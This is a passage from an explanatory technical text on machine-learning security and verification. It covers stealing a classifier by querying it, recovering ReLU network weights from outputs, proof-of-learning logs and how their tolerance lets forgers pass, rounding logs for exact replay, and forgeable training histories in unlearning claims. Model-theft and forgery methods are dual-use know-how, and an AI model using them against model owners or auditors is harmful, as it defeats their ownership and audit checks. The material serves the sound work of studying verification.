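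Theft doesn't require high fidelity. The house-number classifier was 97.4% accurate. A thief who didn't know r, but had the classifier's 73,257 training pictures without their labels, asked it to label 4,000 of them and trained a copy that was 97.1% accurate. With 250 labels, the copy was still 95.8% accurate.

An attacker who wants a stand-in for the target model has a harder task, because a single retrained copy agrees with the target on only about two thirds of adversarial examples. The attacker can train many copies and look for inputs that fool most of them, as in the Gmail experiments.

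### Recovering weights without training

An attacker can also avoid the randomness of training by working out the function directly from the target's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network's output is piecewise linear, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes 3 × ReLU(2x − 1). Its output is zero until x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds the position of the bend and the change in slope can write down 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5), which gives the same answer for every x. The attacker can't recover the original weights 2 and 3, because only their product affects the output.

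With more inputs and units, the attacker searches along random lines for bends, computes each unit's weights from the change in slope, and then solves linear equations for the output layer. The calculation doesn't use r, but it requires the network's raw scores as 64-bit numbers, and the researchers built the method only for two-layer networks. They also proved that for some networks, the number of queries required grows exponentially with the network's width.

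### Proof-of-learning

Someone who steals a model's parameters has the trained model h but not the training steps that produced it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed using a record of those steps as evidence of who trained the model. A client could use the same record to check work done by an outside trainer.

During training, the owner keeps a log containing

- the weights after every k steps, called checkpoints
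- a list of the examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples, which would change if anyone altered the data
- the learning rate and other settings.

The owner encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. If a dispute arises, the verifier starts from a logged checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps with the logged batches, and gets weights W′_{t+k}. The log passes if

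distance(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance for rounding differences. Since every repeated segment starts from a logged checkpoint, the honest drift covers only k steps and not the whole run.

From each pass through the data, the verifier repeats only the Q segments with the largest weight changes. Genuine steps tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expect a forger's shortcuts to show up as large jumps. Suppose training takes 100 passes of 400 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. A 100-megabyte model then needs 40 gigabytes of checkpoints. With Q = 1, the verifier repeats a quarter of the training and will almost certainly need nearly all the data.

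The verifier must also check the log's starting weights, because a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky initialization. The verifier either uses a statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to check whether the initial weights look random, or asks for a separate proof for the pretrained model that training started from. The backdoored weights built by Collins and colleagues passed the statistical test. It can expose a trained network presented as an untrained one, but not careful tampering with r.

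Jia and colleagues assume that the forger knows the architecture, the data and the final weights, but not the training randomness r. They argue that working backwards from the final weights to plausible initial weights takes at least as much computation as training.

### Why the tolerance is a weakness

A check with a tolerance accepts any log that comes close enough, not just the true one. The tolerance must be at least as large as the drift between honest runs on two machines, and a forger can make any change that stays within it. When the check restarts each segment from a logged checkpoint, it ignores departures in earlier segments, so departures that are individually acceptable can add up over a long run.

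A distance also reduces millions of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall below the same threshold, as Thudi and colleagues point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Saving checkpoints more often allows a tighter threshold but takes more storage.

Later researchers forged such proofs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved problems how to make the proofs withstand determined forgers and how to make them work at large scale.

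### Logging the rounding

Without a tolerance, the two runs must match exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across different types of GPU. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Adding numbers in a different order mostly changes the last digits of the 64-bit results, so rounding usually removes the discrepancy.

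Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly between two rounded values. Suppose the trainer's and auditor's machines both round to two decimal places. The trainer's machine gets 1.23499 and rounds down to 1.23, while the auditor's gets 1.23501 and rounds up to 1.24. To prevent this, the trainer records "down" and the auditor rounds down as well.

The auditor must not copy the trainer's rounding direction when the trainer's result is already close to a rounded value. If the trainer gets 1.23001 and the auditor gets 1.22999, both should end at 1.23, so the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. Copying "down" would take the auditor to 1.22. The trainer therefore records "ignore" in these cases.

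When repeating the training correctly gives exactly the same weights, the two parties can compare hashes instead of weights. They arrange the hashes of all the checkpoints in a tree in which each entry is a hash of the two below it, so the top hash covers the whole run. If the top hashes differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where the runs differ. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten steps, and a judge then has to repeat only the short piece of training that leads to that checkpoint.

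Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. In every pairing, the trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. Handling the log made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. They note that the high-precision arithmetic slows training further.

Storage is the bigger burden. The compressed log took about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run made 100 passes over the data, in about 78,000 steps, so its full log comes to roughly 7.5 terabytes, while the network's weights fill less than a tenth of a gigabyte. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

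A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could make those few decisions to suit themselves. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk, since every model the trainer could reach that way still comes from the agreed data and settings. They also found that rounding moved the weights much less than changing the data order did. But on CIFAR-10, rounding alone changed as many predictions as data order. Rounding to fewer digits may be the better defense. At 26 or 27 bits, the machines' rounded results never differed in these tests, so the trainer had no decisions to exploit.

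Cryptographic proofs of training don't require the trainer to trust an auditor with the data and parameters, but they take far longer. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes per step on a simplified image network, with 16 images per step. At that rate, one pass through CIFAR-10 would take about 48 days. Their own method took six seconds per step, or a little over five hours per pass.

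### Making training repeatable from the start

A training run can be repeated without a rounding log if every machine adds numbers in the same order, but this can slow training. Zhuang and colleagues found that ten common image networks took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long to train on single GPUs when restricted to repeatable operations. A test network with large filters took up to 7.5 times as long on an older chip.

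Google's TPUs, AI chips built to run deterministically, gave identical results whenever the seed was the same, but the results still depended on the order of the data. The researchers put all 50,000 training pictures into a single batch, so shuffling them could not change the exact average gradient. The networks still ended with different predictions because shuffling changed the order of the additions.

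Software has improved since then. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called RepDL now provides training that repeats bit for bit. Most of the other tools it lists apply only to running finished language models. Cooper and colleagues showed that fixing the order of addition can also make different NVIDIA chips give the same result for matrix multiplication.

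Experiments by Conde and colleagues show how much a verifier has to hold fixed. They ran, but did not train, six image generators. Repeating a run exactly always gave bit-identical pictures. But when they used the same prompts and seeds to generate pictures in batches instead of one at a time, none of 100 pictures from a 34-billion-parameter model matched. Batch size, like the type of GPU, had affected the rounding.

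Large models train on many machines at once, so the additions can happen in even more orders. Srivastava and colleagues leave that case to future work, and Zhuang and colleagues did not test it.

### Different data, same model

Exact repetition can show that certain data and random numbers produce a model, but not that the model came from them. The training function can return the same h for different data. For example, the weight in the one-weight model can end at 0.5 with or without example A.

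Two runs on different data can even agree at every step. Suppose the one-weight model trains on both of its examples, (1, 1) and (1, 0), at once. The average gradient is ((w − 1) + w)/2, or w − 0.5. If both examples were (1, 0.5) instead, the average gradient would be the same. The two datasets share no example, but they give identical checkpoints from the same starting weight.

Thudi and colleagues applied this to machine unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain without the record. But if some run without the record could have produced the company's existing model, the company can point to that run and claim to have unlearned the record without changing the model. They therefore argue that unlearning should be defined by the procedure a company carries out, which an auditor can check, rather than by the resulting parameters.

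A company could respond to a membership inference attack in the same way, by producing a log that leaves out the record in question. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls training forgeable if other data can produce almost the same updates as the original data.

Parameters can still rule out a claimed training history. In the one-weight model, for example, a final weight of 0.25 rules out training without A. But parameters that match a claimed history do not confirm it.

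How worrying this is depends on the word "almost". In a batch of 64 records, replacing one record changes the average gradient by only

(gradient of the new record − gradient of the old record)/64

Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few updates, which will usually be much larger than this. A log with one record swapped could then easily pass.

An exact match is much harder to arrange. A dataset of 50,000 records contains about 10²¹² different batches of 64. If each parameter of a million-parameter network could change in only ten distinguishable ways per step, there would be 10 to the power of one million possible updates. Two different batches will essentially never give the same update unless the data have some special structure, such as duplicate records, or the network already fits some records so well that their gradients round to zero. The one-weight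 example is misleading here because a batch has to match only one number in it.

This makes the rounding log more valuable for deletion claims than for ownership disputes, since the log removes the tolerance that near matches depend on. Srivastava and colleagues also describe a check by Choi and colleagues that tests the checkpoints themselves for signs of the data. The check resisted several known forgeries, but it relies on networks briefly overfitting the examples they were just trained on, which may not always happen.

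An auditor can make forgery even harder by fixing the dataset's hash and the seed before retraining begins. The seed then determines every batch, so the company can't search afterwards for batches that help it forge the run. If the auditor's run matches exactly, the company has almost certainly trained a model without the deleted record, though no replay can show that it has stopped using the old model.
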